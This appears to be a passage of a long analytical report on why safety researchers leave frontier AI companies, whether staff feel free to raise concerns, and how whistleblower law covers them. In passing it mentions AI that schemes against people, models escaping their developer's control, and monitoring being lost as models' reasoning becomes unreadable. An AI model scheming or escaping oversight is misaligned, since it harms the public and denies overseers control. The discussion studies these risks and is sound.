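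| Share of researchers who are very worried | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacements | 25% | 19% | 14% |
| 25% of recruits are very worried | 25% | 20% | 17% |
| 60% of recruits are very worried | 25% | 28% | 30% |

To keep the share at 25%, 40 of the company's 85 first-year recruits (47%) would need to be very worried. A company that recruits people by talking about the dangers of AI might reach a share that high. Coxon himself moved to Anthropic because of its reputation.

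Recruits don't fully replace the people who left, because managers take time to trust a newcomer's warnings. If earning that trust takes two years and 40% of worried recruits leave each year, only 36 in 100 would stay long enough.

People can also change their minds. If a tenth of the 255 researchers who had stayed and were not very worried became worried after an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, about 25 would join the 60 who already were. The worried share would rise to 27% without any hiring. More than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed the July 2026 petition on pacing AI development, so worry was not confined to a few people about to resign.

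Kokotajlo thought departures could change the opinions of those who stay. He told Goldman that what people at a company consider reasonable depends on what the majority thinks and on their incentives. If he is right, a researcher who was mildly worried among 100 very worried colleagues may come to see the same worry as eccentric when only 36 of them are left.

### Where the leavers go

Safety work can continue elsewhere after a researcher leaves, but some parts of it move more easily than others.

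A researcher who joins a rival, as Leike and Burns did, can still use a frontier company's models and computing power. But she loses access to the first company's unreleased models and can no longer rely on the trust of the engineers who built them.

An evaluator offers more independence than an AI company but usually less access. Benton will be able to criticise companies without needing permission from an employer whose product is under review, and he can compare precautions across companies. But an evaluator sees only what companies let it see. His old team could presumably ask a colleague about a strange test result, whereas METR has to negotiate for records. People also move from evaluators to AI companies, as Mikita Balesni did when he left Apollo Research, another evaluator, for OpenAI.

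A former employee who takes a government job could use their knowledge to write rules or test models from several companies. People also move from government to AI companies. Jasmine Wang, for example, led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before she worked at OpenAI. Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, for Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude. Such recruits bring outside experience into companies, so a list of well-known resignations makes the overall change in staffing look worse than it is.

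Some researchers who leave stop doing safety work. If Sharma studies poetry, his knowledge of Anthropic's safeguards will go unused unless a successor has learned it. Coxon also decided to leave the industry, but his job was to make models more capable. His departure might even help safety if it slowed the AI race slightly, though Anthropic can hire another pretraining researcher.

How much these departures matter also depends on whether the research was useful. According to Goldman, the prominent AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun thought in 2024 that people exaggerated AI's threat to humanity. But she notes that AGI safety researchers also developed some of the best methods for stopping current models from writing malware or explaining how to make biological weapons. A company that lost them could therefore become worse at preventing harms that both its critics and supporters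 take seriously.

### The argument over leaving or staying

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose deep learning research helped make today's AI possible, published an open letter, "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies", in the newsletter Transformer. It appeared on the same day as the letter from the three safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed.

Bengio began by admitting that he had long mistakenly told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would deal with it, because he wanted to continue the work he loved. He asked researchers at frontier companies to consider whether they were doing the same.

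He argued that safety work inside the companies was not doing enough to slow the race, and that it sometimes conflicted with making the next model easier to ship. He wrote that company heads had often spoken about the danger but had not done enough to address it. He rejected their argument that a less careful company or country would win if they slowed down, because he thought no company or country was prepared to build such AI safely. He did not expect governments to regulate in time.

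In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that aims to build AI that won't scheme against people and will follow their safety instructions. He said that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it and that it lacked time and people, so he was recruiting as well as giving moral advice. That doesn't make his argument wrong, but a researcher has reason to ask whether LawZero could use her skills as well as her present employer does.

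He acknowledged "real reasons to continue" at a frontier company, above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that he had talked to leaders across the industry, and that OpenAI and Anthropic believed they had to stay at the frontier to do any good with AI.

Benton described another reason safety researchers stay in their jobs. They fear that if their companies stop, less conscientious people will take their place, but that if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. An individual researcher faces a similar problem, because if she quits, someone else will get her job.

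Whether a safety researcher should stay at an AI company depends partly on who would replace her. Suppose she finds six serious faults a year in unreleased models, her replacement would find four, and the company fixes half of the faults it hears about. If she leaves, one more fault a year reaches the public. At an outside evaluator, she might find three faults a year that everyone else would have missed. If the company fixed half of those, she would keep 1.5 a year from reaching the public, which is slightly better than staying. If the evaluator got access so late that the company fixed only a fifth of them, the figure would be 0.6, and she should have stayed.

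Bengio could reply that this arithmetic leaves out the race, since fixing a fault may also let the company launch sooner and start on a more dangerous model. This objection is serious, but it applies much more strongly to some jobs than to others. A company that lost 50 pretraining researchers at once would probably release its next model late, whereas one that lost 50 people who test models might release it sooner and with more faults. Bengio's advice therefore looks better for people with jobs like Coxon's than for the safety researchers who might seem its natural audience.

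The number of researchers who act together also matters. After one resignation, the company may only have to spend a few months recruiting, unless the resignation attracts as much attention as Coxon's did. A hundred researchers who threatened to leave unless the company met a stated condition, such as a minimum testing period, would have much more power and might not have to leave. They would be close to Hirschman's ideal critics, who could leave but would rather stay.

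Staying also has a downside that is easy to miss from inside the company. A researcher can always tell herself that her presence will matter at the next launch, and her unvested shares give her a financial motive to believe it. Kokotajlo did not regret joining OpenAI, where he thought he had probably made a positive difference. But he had been considering leaving before the board crisis of November 2023, and he regretted waiting until the following April. To avoid this, a researcher could write down what would make her resign before she takes the job, and give a copy to a friend who doesn't work there.

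## How freely staff speak about safety

Most researchers who worry about their company stay in their jobs, and much of their value to safety depends on whether they voice their concerns. A researcher can stay silent without anyone noticing. A chilling effect occurs when people who have not been punished keep quiet because they fear they could be.

### How one dismissal can silence many people

Suppose a company dismisses a researcher, and his colleagues hear only that he mishandled information. A woman on his team has been meaning to write a blunt memo about a launch. Before the dismissal, she thought the memo had a 1% chance of getting her fired. Now she thinks the chance is 5%. She has $2 million in unvested shares, so her expected loss from writing the memo has risen from $20,000 to $100,000, although the memo would help the company as much as before.

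She also has to guess what he did wrong. If the company tells staff that he emailed a training log to a competitor, she learns only to avoid something she never planned to do. If she hears only that the trouble was his contact with an outside evaluator, she may stop answering the evaluator's questions or having lunch with a friend who works there. A vague explanation will usually silence more people than a precise one, so a company with decent reasons for being vague can frighten its staff without wanting to.

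Small drops in each person's willingness to speak can make it much more likely that nobody reports a problem. If five people notice a model behaving oddly during a test, and each has a 30% chance of reporting it regardless of what the others do, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.7⁵, or 17%. If a dismissal cuts each person's chance of reporting to 10%, that figure rises to 0.9⁵, or 59%.

People watch each other before they speak. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described the consequences in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One person will riot whatever happens, a second will join once one person has started, a third once two have, and so on, until all 100 are rioting. If somebody who needs two others replaces the person who needed one, only the first person riots, although the crowd is almost the same.

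If 100 researchers were arranged like this and their company dismissed the one who always speaks first, the other 99 would stay silent. Their opinions would not have changed, but a manager could easily mistake their silence for agreement. Granovetter chose his numbers so that removing one person could change how the whole crowd behaved, and no real company is so neatly balanced. Still, the example shows why it is risky to infer people's opinions from what they are willing to do in public.

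James Detert and Amy Edmondson, who study organisations, interviewed nearly 200 people at a large technology company for *Why Employees Are Afraid to Speak* (2007). Many held back even though nobody had ever punished them for speaking up. Some repeated stories about a colleague who had spoken frankly and was then suddenly gone. Employees also kept quiet about ideas for improving products, because the risk to themselves felt immediate and the benefit to the company was uncertain. A safety researcher deciding whether to warn about a future model faces the same trade-off, since nobody may ever know whether the warning prevented anything.

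### Why better teams can report more mistakes

Edmondson had discovered in the 1990s how misleading reports can be, when she joined a study of medication errors at two hospitals. Over six months, trained investigators looked for errors in eight units by reading patients' charts and talking to staff. Edmondson separately surveyed the staff about their leaders and their teamwork. She expected the better teams to make fewer mistakes.

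She found instead that units with better leadership and working relationships tended to have more detected errors. The rates ranged from about 2 detected errors per 1,000 patient-days in one unit to about 24 in another.

Edmondson suspected that the better teams were admitting more mistakes rather than making more. To check, she sent in a research assistant who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results. He watched the staff at work, interviewed them, and ranked the units by how open they were. His ranking closely matched the ranking by detected errors. In the most open unit, a nurse said that mistakes were serious because the drugs were so toxic, so people were never afraid to tell the manager. Nurses in less open units described being blamed or put on trial.

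She published the results in 1996 as *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*. The study covered only eight units, and nobody knew how many errors each had really made. Some of the better teams may also have had sicker patients who needed more drugs. But the assistant's independent ranking makes it hard to believe that good teamwork caused the extra errors.

In 1999 Edmondson published a larger study, of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, that popularized the term "psychological safety". She defined it as a shared belief that a team "is safe for interpersonal risk taking". Teams with more of it were more likely to ask for help and discuss their mistakes, though this study also found only a correlation.

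The hospital result suggests that it is hard to compare AI companies' safety by counting reported mistakes. Imagine that staff at one company make 40 safety mistakes in a year and report 30, while staff at another make 60 and report 12. Judged by reports alone, the second company would look much safer, even though its staff made more mistakes. A company that praised its managers for a low number of reports would encourage them to discourage reporting.

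Measuring how much staff withhold requires a second count that doesn't depend on their willingness to report. Edmondson had investigators who read the charts. At an AI company, outside reviewers could ask after an incident who had already known about the fault and whom they had told. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they had not shared with senior managers. If reviewers heard about ten problems in interviews and managers knew of only four, the gap would be a rough measure of what staff withhold from managers. But the paper also lists self-censorship among the obstacles to such reviews, so even the reviewers' count may be too low.

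Frightened employees may not answer staff surveys candidly because they doubt that the surveys are anonymous. They may be right, since someone who is the only person on her team testing models for biological risks could be identified from her answers. There seems to be no public survey of a representative sample of staff at frontier AI companies on whether they feel able to object.

### What happened before the Challenger accident

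A workplace can also fail when people do speak. The best-known example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's two booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters for NASA, knew that hot gas had damaged these seals on earlier flights. In July 1985 one of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, wrote to the company's vice president of engineering that a failure would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol set up a task force to improve the seals, but its members struggled to get the help they needed, and one of them began a progress report that October with the word "HELP!"

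On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a freezing night before Challenger's launch. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and its seals had come back badly damaged. In a conference call that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F. NASA managers on the call were unhappy, and one of them, Lawrence Mulloy, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?"

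Thiokol's managers left the call to talk privately. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued their case again but gave up when nobody seemed to be listening. A senior manager told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend the launch without asking the engineers to vote. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed it. The NASA officials who had the final say never heard about the argument. The next morning, the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

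Boisjoly had objected in writing six months earlier, and several of his colleagues objected out loud the night before the launch, so fear did not keep the engineers quiet. Their warning didn't reach the top because each group of managers passed on the conclusion and left out the disagreement. The engineers were used to showing that a launch was safe, but they felt that during the call they were asked to prove it was unsafe, with hardly any data from cold weather.

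The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that people at NASA and Thiokol had slowly become used to damaged seals. Every shuttle that came home with a scorched O-ring seemed to be more evidence that the joint could tolerate the damage. She called this the "normalization of deviance" and argued that the managers had not knowingly gambled with seven lives.

McDonald and Boisjoly were later punished for speaking to outsiders. They had told a presidential commission about the conference call. Thiokol took away much of McDonald's responsibility and restored it only after members of Congress protested. He then led the redesign of the joint. Some of Boisjoly's colleagues shunned him, and he left the company.

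Unlike a rocket, a model can usually be withdrawn a day after its release. But a safety researcher, like a rocket engineer, will often have little data about a danger that has not yet happened, and her managers may also want her to prove that the launch is unsafe. If her memo reaches the chief executive as one line in a summary, the company may launch without its leaders knowing that anyone objected, however freely she spoke to her own manager.

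### Fear at OpenAI after the dismissals

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 have made the most direct claim of a chilling effect at an AI company. Korbak and the other two wrote in a letter that the firings, and the way people inside and outside the company had talked about them, had made their former colleagues "afraid to speak". They wrote that until the week before, staff could disagree openly and the company encouraged them to consult independent safety organisations. They asked OpenAI to reaffirm that culture publicly and to circulate the letter among staff.

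The dismissed staff who wrote the letter had an obvious interest in showing that their dismissals did harm. They wrote it only a week later, when they no longer worked there, so they were probably relying on what friends told them. The letter doesn't identify anyone who kept quiet or any warning that was held back. But a frightened employee would hardly want to be named, so most of this evidence would be missing even if the letter were right.

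Their praise for the old culture is more persuasive than their criticism of the new one, because people who have just lost their jobs have little reason to flatter the company. But the praise doesn't quite fit the evidence from 2024, when all four people who signed the Right to Warn letter while working at OpenAI withheld their names. The culture may have improved after the letter. Or perhaps employees could speak freely to colleagues but not to the public, which would make both accounts correct.

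In the memo replying to the three, OpenAI's research leader at least promised that the company doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. Such a promise is most useful to employees who already trust the company. A nervous researcher would learn more from seeing a colleague raise a serious objection and get promoted the following year.

### David Robinson's resignation

On 3 October 2026, two days after the dismissals became public, *The Atlantic* published an essay by a second critic, David Robinson, titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". Robinson had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and had recently resigned. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between his resignation and the three dismissals.

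Robinson helped draft OpenAI's preparedness framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He wrote that after three and a half years he was "among the longest-tenured employees at the company". That is alarming because, if three and a half years makes someone a veteran, few people at OpenAI can remember how the company handled a similar problem five launches ago.

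Robinson mainly criticized what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems, looking for problems and then strengthening the safeguards. He argued that a company working this way is bound to have failures from time to time, and that the failures get bigger as the systems become more capable. He gave the Hugging Face break-in as an example. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, quoted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

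There is a good case for iterative deployment, because developers can't foresee everything that millions of users will try, and a fault may be easier to fix in a weak model than in a strong one. But the method depends on people treating each failure as a warning. People at Thiokol and NASA instead took damaged seals as evidence that the shuttle could fly with them.

Robinson wrote that OpenAI was failing to take enough care "as the company sprints from one launch to the next", though he described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. At least in the passages that reporters quoted, he did not use "broken" to mean that staff were afraid to speak. A team can discuss its mistakes openly and still be too rushed to fix them. His essay is therefore good evidence about the pace of work at OpenAI, where he saw a dozen launches, but it does little to support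 the claim of a chilling effect. Its publication after he left doesn't prove much either, since he may have left for the reasons he gave.

OpenAI told Reuters that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it would "pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". According to Constantin, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was also tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. Constantin also reports that in the same week OpenAI shelved the launch of an Astra model that had failed the company's own safety tests.

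This counts in OpenAI's favor because somebody ran the tests and reported a result that the launch team cannot have wanted, and executives acted on it. A chief executive who cancels a launch because of a bad result also shows staff that reporting one is worthwhile. Robinson could fairly answer that a company which plans a launch and cancels it at the last minute is still relying on catching its mistakes late.

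### Warnings from people who kept their jobs

Events at Anthropic a month earlier suggest that fear is not widespread among safety staff. The day after Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving because AI companies were gambling with people's lives, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. "Jacob is correct here; we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, as quoted by The Next Web. He personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade.

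Hubinger added that Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, and was "not clearly on track" to find one. His first remark was close to Anthropic's usual message, since its leaders have often described AI as dangerous, but the second is much more awkward for an employer. He made it ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, when investors were deciding what the company was worth. Anthropic is not known to have punished him for it.

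The largest public statement by staff was *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short text released in July by employees of several AI companies. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They added that no company or country wanted to slow down alone, and that nobody had the means to slow everyone down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a joint slowdown.

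The number of signatories grew quickly:

- 1,134 on 28 July, the day of publication, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*
- more than 1,200 on 29 July, including senior executives, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*
- 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026)

On the first evening, Andrew Trask compared the signatures with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) quotes the results:

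| Company | Signatures on 28 July 2026 | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

OpenAI's total later reached 394, the number that Korbak and colleagues gave in October.

The last column can't be used to rank companies by how free their staff feel to speak. The LinkedIn totals include salespeople, lawyers and former employees who haven't updated their profiles. If 1,500 of OpenAI's employees did technical research and all 350 signatories were among them, 23% of its researchers would have signed. Anthropic also recruits people who worry about AI, so more of its staff would probably sign even if staff at every company felt equally safe. Whoever organised the letter may also have had more friends at Anthropic.

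Several hundred OpenAI employees were willing to sign the letter, which expressed concern about the speed of AI development. But the letter was mild. The signatories asked a government for tools that somebody might need later, and did not call for an immediate slowdown or accuse any company of acting badly.

Employees came closer to taking a competitor's side in another letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". More than 450 people, nearly 400 of them from Google and the rest from OpenAI, urged their own companies to support Anthropic in a dispute with the Pentagon. They wanted their leaders to keep refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in solidarity with Anthropic*. A manager who considered any praise for a rival disloyal would have objected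 to the letter, but the signatories criticised the government's demands more than their employers' conduct and asked the companies to stand together.

Staff have also been arguing in private. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. People were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

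This is the best recent sign that OpenAI employees were still disagreeing with each other nearly two months after the dismissals, but it doesn't show that they felt secure. Employees may argue fiercely over lunch without writing any of it down, and those who describe their company's internal debates to a reporter often do so because they can't get an answer any other way.

### Why some warnings seem safer than others

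Hundreds of people have warned about AI in public without any known penalty, while others say colleagues are afraid to speak up. Both could be true if some kinds of speech are much safer than others. Five well-known cases help to compare possible reasons for the difference.

| Statement | Did it concern specific company facts or plans? | How many people made it? | Did the company's leaders agree? | What happened to them |
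|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | No | Over 1,300 | Some of them signed it | No known punishment |
| Hubinger's post, 2026 | Partly | One | Largely, about the danger | No known punishment |
| Right to Warn, 2024 | Very little | 13 | Only that debate matters | Six had withheld their names |
| Aschenbrenner's memo on weak security | Yes | One | No | A warning, then dismissal over an alleged leak |
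| Beiermeister's opposition to adult mode | Yes | Not known | No | Dismissal for alleged discrimination |

OpenAI denies that the last two people lost their jobs because of their objections, and nobody has proved otherwise. These cases also all reached the newspapers. A table like this would leave out an engineer who objected to a test, persuaded her manager and went back to work.

The difference between general warnings and company facts best explains the cases. A person who says that AI could be catastrophic reveals no secret and accuses no particular colleague, so her colleagues have less reason to feel the reproach that people felt in the experiments on dissent. A person who says that her company cut a particular test short reveals a secret and accuses particular colleagues, and she may also break her confidentiality agreement. Hubinger's post is a partial exception, because he said specifically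 that Anthropic had no plan. But he described no document, model or decision, and most people who follow the subject could have guessed this.

**Seniority.** Ingrid Nembhard and Edmondson studied 23 neonatal intensive care units in *Making It Safe* (2006) and found that doctors felt safer speaking up than nurses did, and nurses felt safer than respiratory therapists. The difference was smaller where leaders invited and appreciated other people's comments. Seniority may also make staff at AI companies feel safer speaking up. The signatories of Pacing the Frontier included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Hubinger leads a large area of research. But Ryan Beiermeister was also a senior executive, and if OpenAI punished her for her opinion, as she might suspect, her position did not protect her.

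Employees who sign a letter together are safer than someone who signs alone. If OpenAI punished five of the 350 employees who signed on the first day, chosen at random, each would face a risk of about 1.4%. A letter also solves Granovetter's problem, because people who will speak only if others do can see how many have already signed. That may be why the total grew by nearly 200 in five days, though publicity alone could have caused the increase. Safety in numbers doesn't explain why Hubinger felt able to post by himself.

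**Agreement with company leaders.** It takes little courage for staff to say what their bosses are saying, and company leaders soon agreed with the staff who had asked for ways to slow AI down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, signed the request in July, so OpenAI researchers who signed it were agreeing with him. In September Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman backed the plan.

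Yet the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed agreed with at least some of its leaders about the danger. Jasmine Wang had coined the term "pacing". In their letter, the three quoted Pachocki's public worry that people are losing the ability to monitor models by reading their reasoning, the problem Korbak and Balesni were working on. OpenAI dismissed them over how they had allegedly handled information, which again suggests that sharing company facts is riskier for staff than sharing opinions.

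These explanations overlap too much to be told apart using a handful of cases. The most useful case would be a junior researcher who, acting alone, publicly criticised a particular decision her chief executive had defended, and who still worked at the company two years later. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind came fairly close when he signed the Right to Warn letter by name, but most of the other signatories and most of the complaints came from OpenAI.

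If staff can safely give general warnings but not specific ones, the public will learn a lot about what AI researchers fear but very little about whether a given model is ready, which is the information that might stop a bad launch. Some of that information should stay inside the company, where researchers can show colleagues the test results without helping an attacker. So public silence about specific faults isn't necessarily a bad sign if staff are reporting them internally, but outsiders have no good way to check whether they are.

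### What speak-up ratings measure

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, including "speak-up culture". These frameworks are published policies that describe how each company handles catastrophic risks. On speak-up culture, Anthropic and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 90%. Microsoft and xAI scored 75%, and OpenAI scored 25%. The other seven, including Google DeepMind and Meta, scored 10% or less.

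Anthropic earned its score with several written commitments. Staff can anonymously tell the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the framework, if they think the company is breaking it. The company promised a policy to protect these staff from retaliation and a way to take complaints about the officer to the board. It was also the only company in the study to promise not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns. OpenAI's framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but included no commitment against retaliation.

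The scores measure what companies have written down. Stelling and colleagues warn that published commitments may not match what happens inside a company, and note that they checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. OpenAI could have raised its score by copying into its framework the sentence in its October memo about not dismissing people for raising concerns, but the three researchers would still have lost their jobs and their colleagues would feel no safer.

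Speak-up culture scores did not predict whether staff at xAI or Google DeepMind would speak out by signing the July letter. xAI scored 75%, but Mowshowitz noted that it was the one leading company conspicuously missing from the signatures. Google DeepMind scored 10% or less, yet 199 employees of Google and Google DeepMind signed on the first day. xAI's employees may have disagreed with the letter.

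The ranking also changes on a separate criterion, whether somebody has the job of challenging management's decisions, where OpenAI scored 50% and Anthropic 25%. OpenAI has a standing Safety Advisory Group that reviews the evidence on a model's risks and makes recommendations, although its leaders can decide without the group. Anthropic asks for internal and outside comments but had no standing body of this kind. A researcher at OpenAI might therefore have a better place to raise an objection than one at Anthropic, but a weaker promise of protection for raising it.

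Written promises are still useful because an employee can quote one to her manager, and a journalist can quote it to the company. But a promise of anonymity can't protect everyone, even when the company keeps it. If three people ran a test and two of them wanted to launch, their manager will know who sent an anonymous report about it.

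## Legal protection, internal channels and outside evaluators

A researcher who knows about a specific fault needs someone she can safely tell. In 2026, she could safely tell a few people under California law and a few more under her company's own policy. At Anthropic and OpenAI, she might also find an outside evaluator working on site.

### Dangers that break no law

Most whistleblower statutes cover reports of legal violations. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, for example, protects an employee who tells a government agency or a superior about what she reasonably believes is a breach of a statute or regulation. If she finds that an unreleased model can help plan a poisoning, she may have no breach to report, because no statute forbids training such a model. Her lawyer would have to look for a related offence, such as a misleading statement to investors. The Right to Warn letter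 objected to this gap in 2024.

An employee who loyally takes a concern to her managers first, as companies ask, can have less protection under the Dodd-Frank Act, a US finance law, than one who goes straight to the regulator. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, explains why in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). The US Supreme Court has ruled that the act protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC.

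AIWI also cites research on companies that retaliated against whistleblowers protected by federal law. In more than nine cases out of ten, the employee had reported the problem internally. But if nine in ten whistleblowers start by reporting internally, they would make up nine in ten retaliation cases even if internal reporting were no riskier than any other kind.

### What SB 53 covers

California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train the largest AI models and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

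The California law's main whistleblower protections are for a "covered employee". Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes this as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risks of critical safety incidents. That clearly includes a researcher who tests models for biological risk, but not a salesperson. Jacob Coxon, whose job at Anthropic was to make models more capable, probably would not have qualified either.

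The danger has to be very large. Booth (2025), in *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers*, gives the threshold as 50 lives or $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come from a single incident, and the model must contribute to it in one of these ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
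- by escaping the control of its developer or user

A chatbot that encouraged 60 people to harm themselves in 60 separate conversations would probably fall outside the definition, however many of them died.

For the Act to protect her, a researcher needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, but she doesn't have to prove that a disaster is coming. Saying that AI could kill everyone is not specific enough, though staff seem able to say that safely anyway. The more detailed warnings that the Act does protect appear to be riskier to give.

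She can also report a violation of the Act itself, which may be the bigger change. The Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. When Bommasani and colleagues wrote in June 2025, a company could ignore its own safety policy without breaking any law. Now a researcher who sees her company skip a test it promised can report a legal violation. But this also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a commitment to three weeks of testing gives her much more to report than a promise of "appropriate" testing.

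The Act protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the reported problem. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* describes the internal recipients as compliance officers, which is slightly narrower than the Act's list.

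Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly summaries to officers and directors, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). They must tell all employees about their rights in writing each year, and employees must acknowledge the notice.

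A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and she can ask for an order protecting her while the case continues. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers' fees, according to the official digest of the bill published by CalMatters. To win, she must show that her report contributed to the company's decision. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for independent reasons. In a dismissal case, this roughly means that the company, which holds most of the evidence, must show it would have dismissed an employee who behaved the same way but made no report.

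Critics say late amendments narrowed the Act. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the Assembly rewrote much of the bill on 5 September 2025, less than four weeks before the governor signed it. Earlier drafts had protected contractors as well as employees. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the secure channel and the posting of rights in workplaces but found the Act's whistleblower protections inadequate overall.

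The argument for a narrow definition is that safety staff are the most likely to find and understand a catastrophic danger. But this argument fails when an engineer notices something odd in a training run, or when a contractor who reads thousands of model answers finds a worrying pattern.

### One danger, four listeners

Suppose a researcher tests models for biological risk at a large AI developer in San Francisco. Nine days before a launch, she finds that the new model gives a novice workable instructions for spreading a pathogen in 14 of 50 attempts. The planned safeguard misses six of those 14, and she tells four people about the results.

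| Whom she tells | Does SB 53 protect the disclosure? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Yes | He has authority over her |
| The state attorney general | Yes | The Act names this office, and she needs no permission from the company |
| An outside evaluator | No | Evaluators are not on the list, even if the company invited them in |
| A journalist | No | Journalists are not on the list |

If she tells all four in one week and loses her job, the company will say it fired her for talking to the journalist. It could argue that it would have fired anyone who sent test results to a newspaper, and a court might well agree. Her protected report to the attorney general would then be of little help to her.

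OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni in October 2026. They say the company objected to their communication with outside safety organisations, so the legal protection for warnings to outside evaluators is the most relevant to their case. SB 53 protects a warning they gave to a manager, but not the same warning given to an evaluator such as METR.

It is reasonable to leave out journalists, because their job is to publish what they learn. The case for leaving out evaluators is weaker, because they often work under confidentiality agreements and may understand a test result better than a lawyer in the attorney general's office. The legislature could protect disclosures to evaluators the company has already given access, which would reveal little to people without access.

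An engineer on the product team who overheard the researcher would have less protection, because she isn't responsible for assessing such risks. She could still make a report under section 1102.5, which covers employees in general, if she reasonably believed that the company was breaking its published framework. But if the framework allowed the launch, she would have no obvious legal protection for reporting the danger.

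### The federal bill and European rules

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect AI workers throughout the United States, including engineers and contractors as well as researchers. It would cover reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law and fewer than 50 lives are at risk. Congress had not enacted the bill when AIWI reviewed the subject in January 2026.

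The European Union's whistleblower directive dates from 2019. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) has an appendix that summarises it for staff. It protects former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and shareholders as well as current employees. It can even protect someone who goes to the press, but only in limited circumstances:

- she has already reported the problem, and nobody took appropriate action in time
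- she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public
- she reasonably believes that the authorities would expose her to retaliation, or that someone may hide or destroy the evidence

With the launch nine days away, the hypothetical researcher might meet the condition about imminent danger and could then tell the journalist. But the directive covers breaches of EU law, so people who report lawful dangers are still unprotected. The EU's AI Act narrows this gap by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. It also extends the directive to people who report breaches of the Act, from 2 August 2026. These rules will mostly help staff in Europe, but many of the people who train and test frontier models work in California.

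### Thirty earlier whistleblowers

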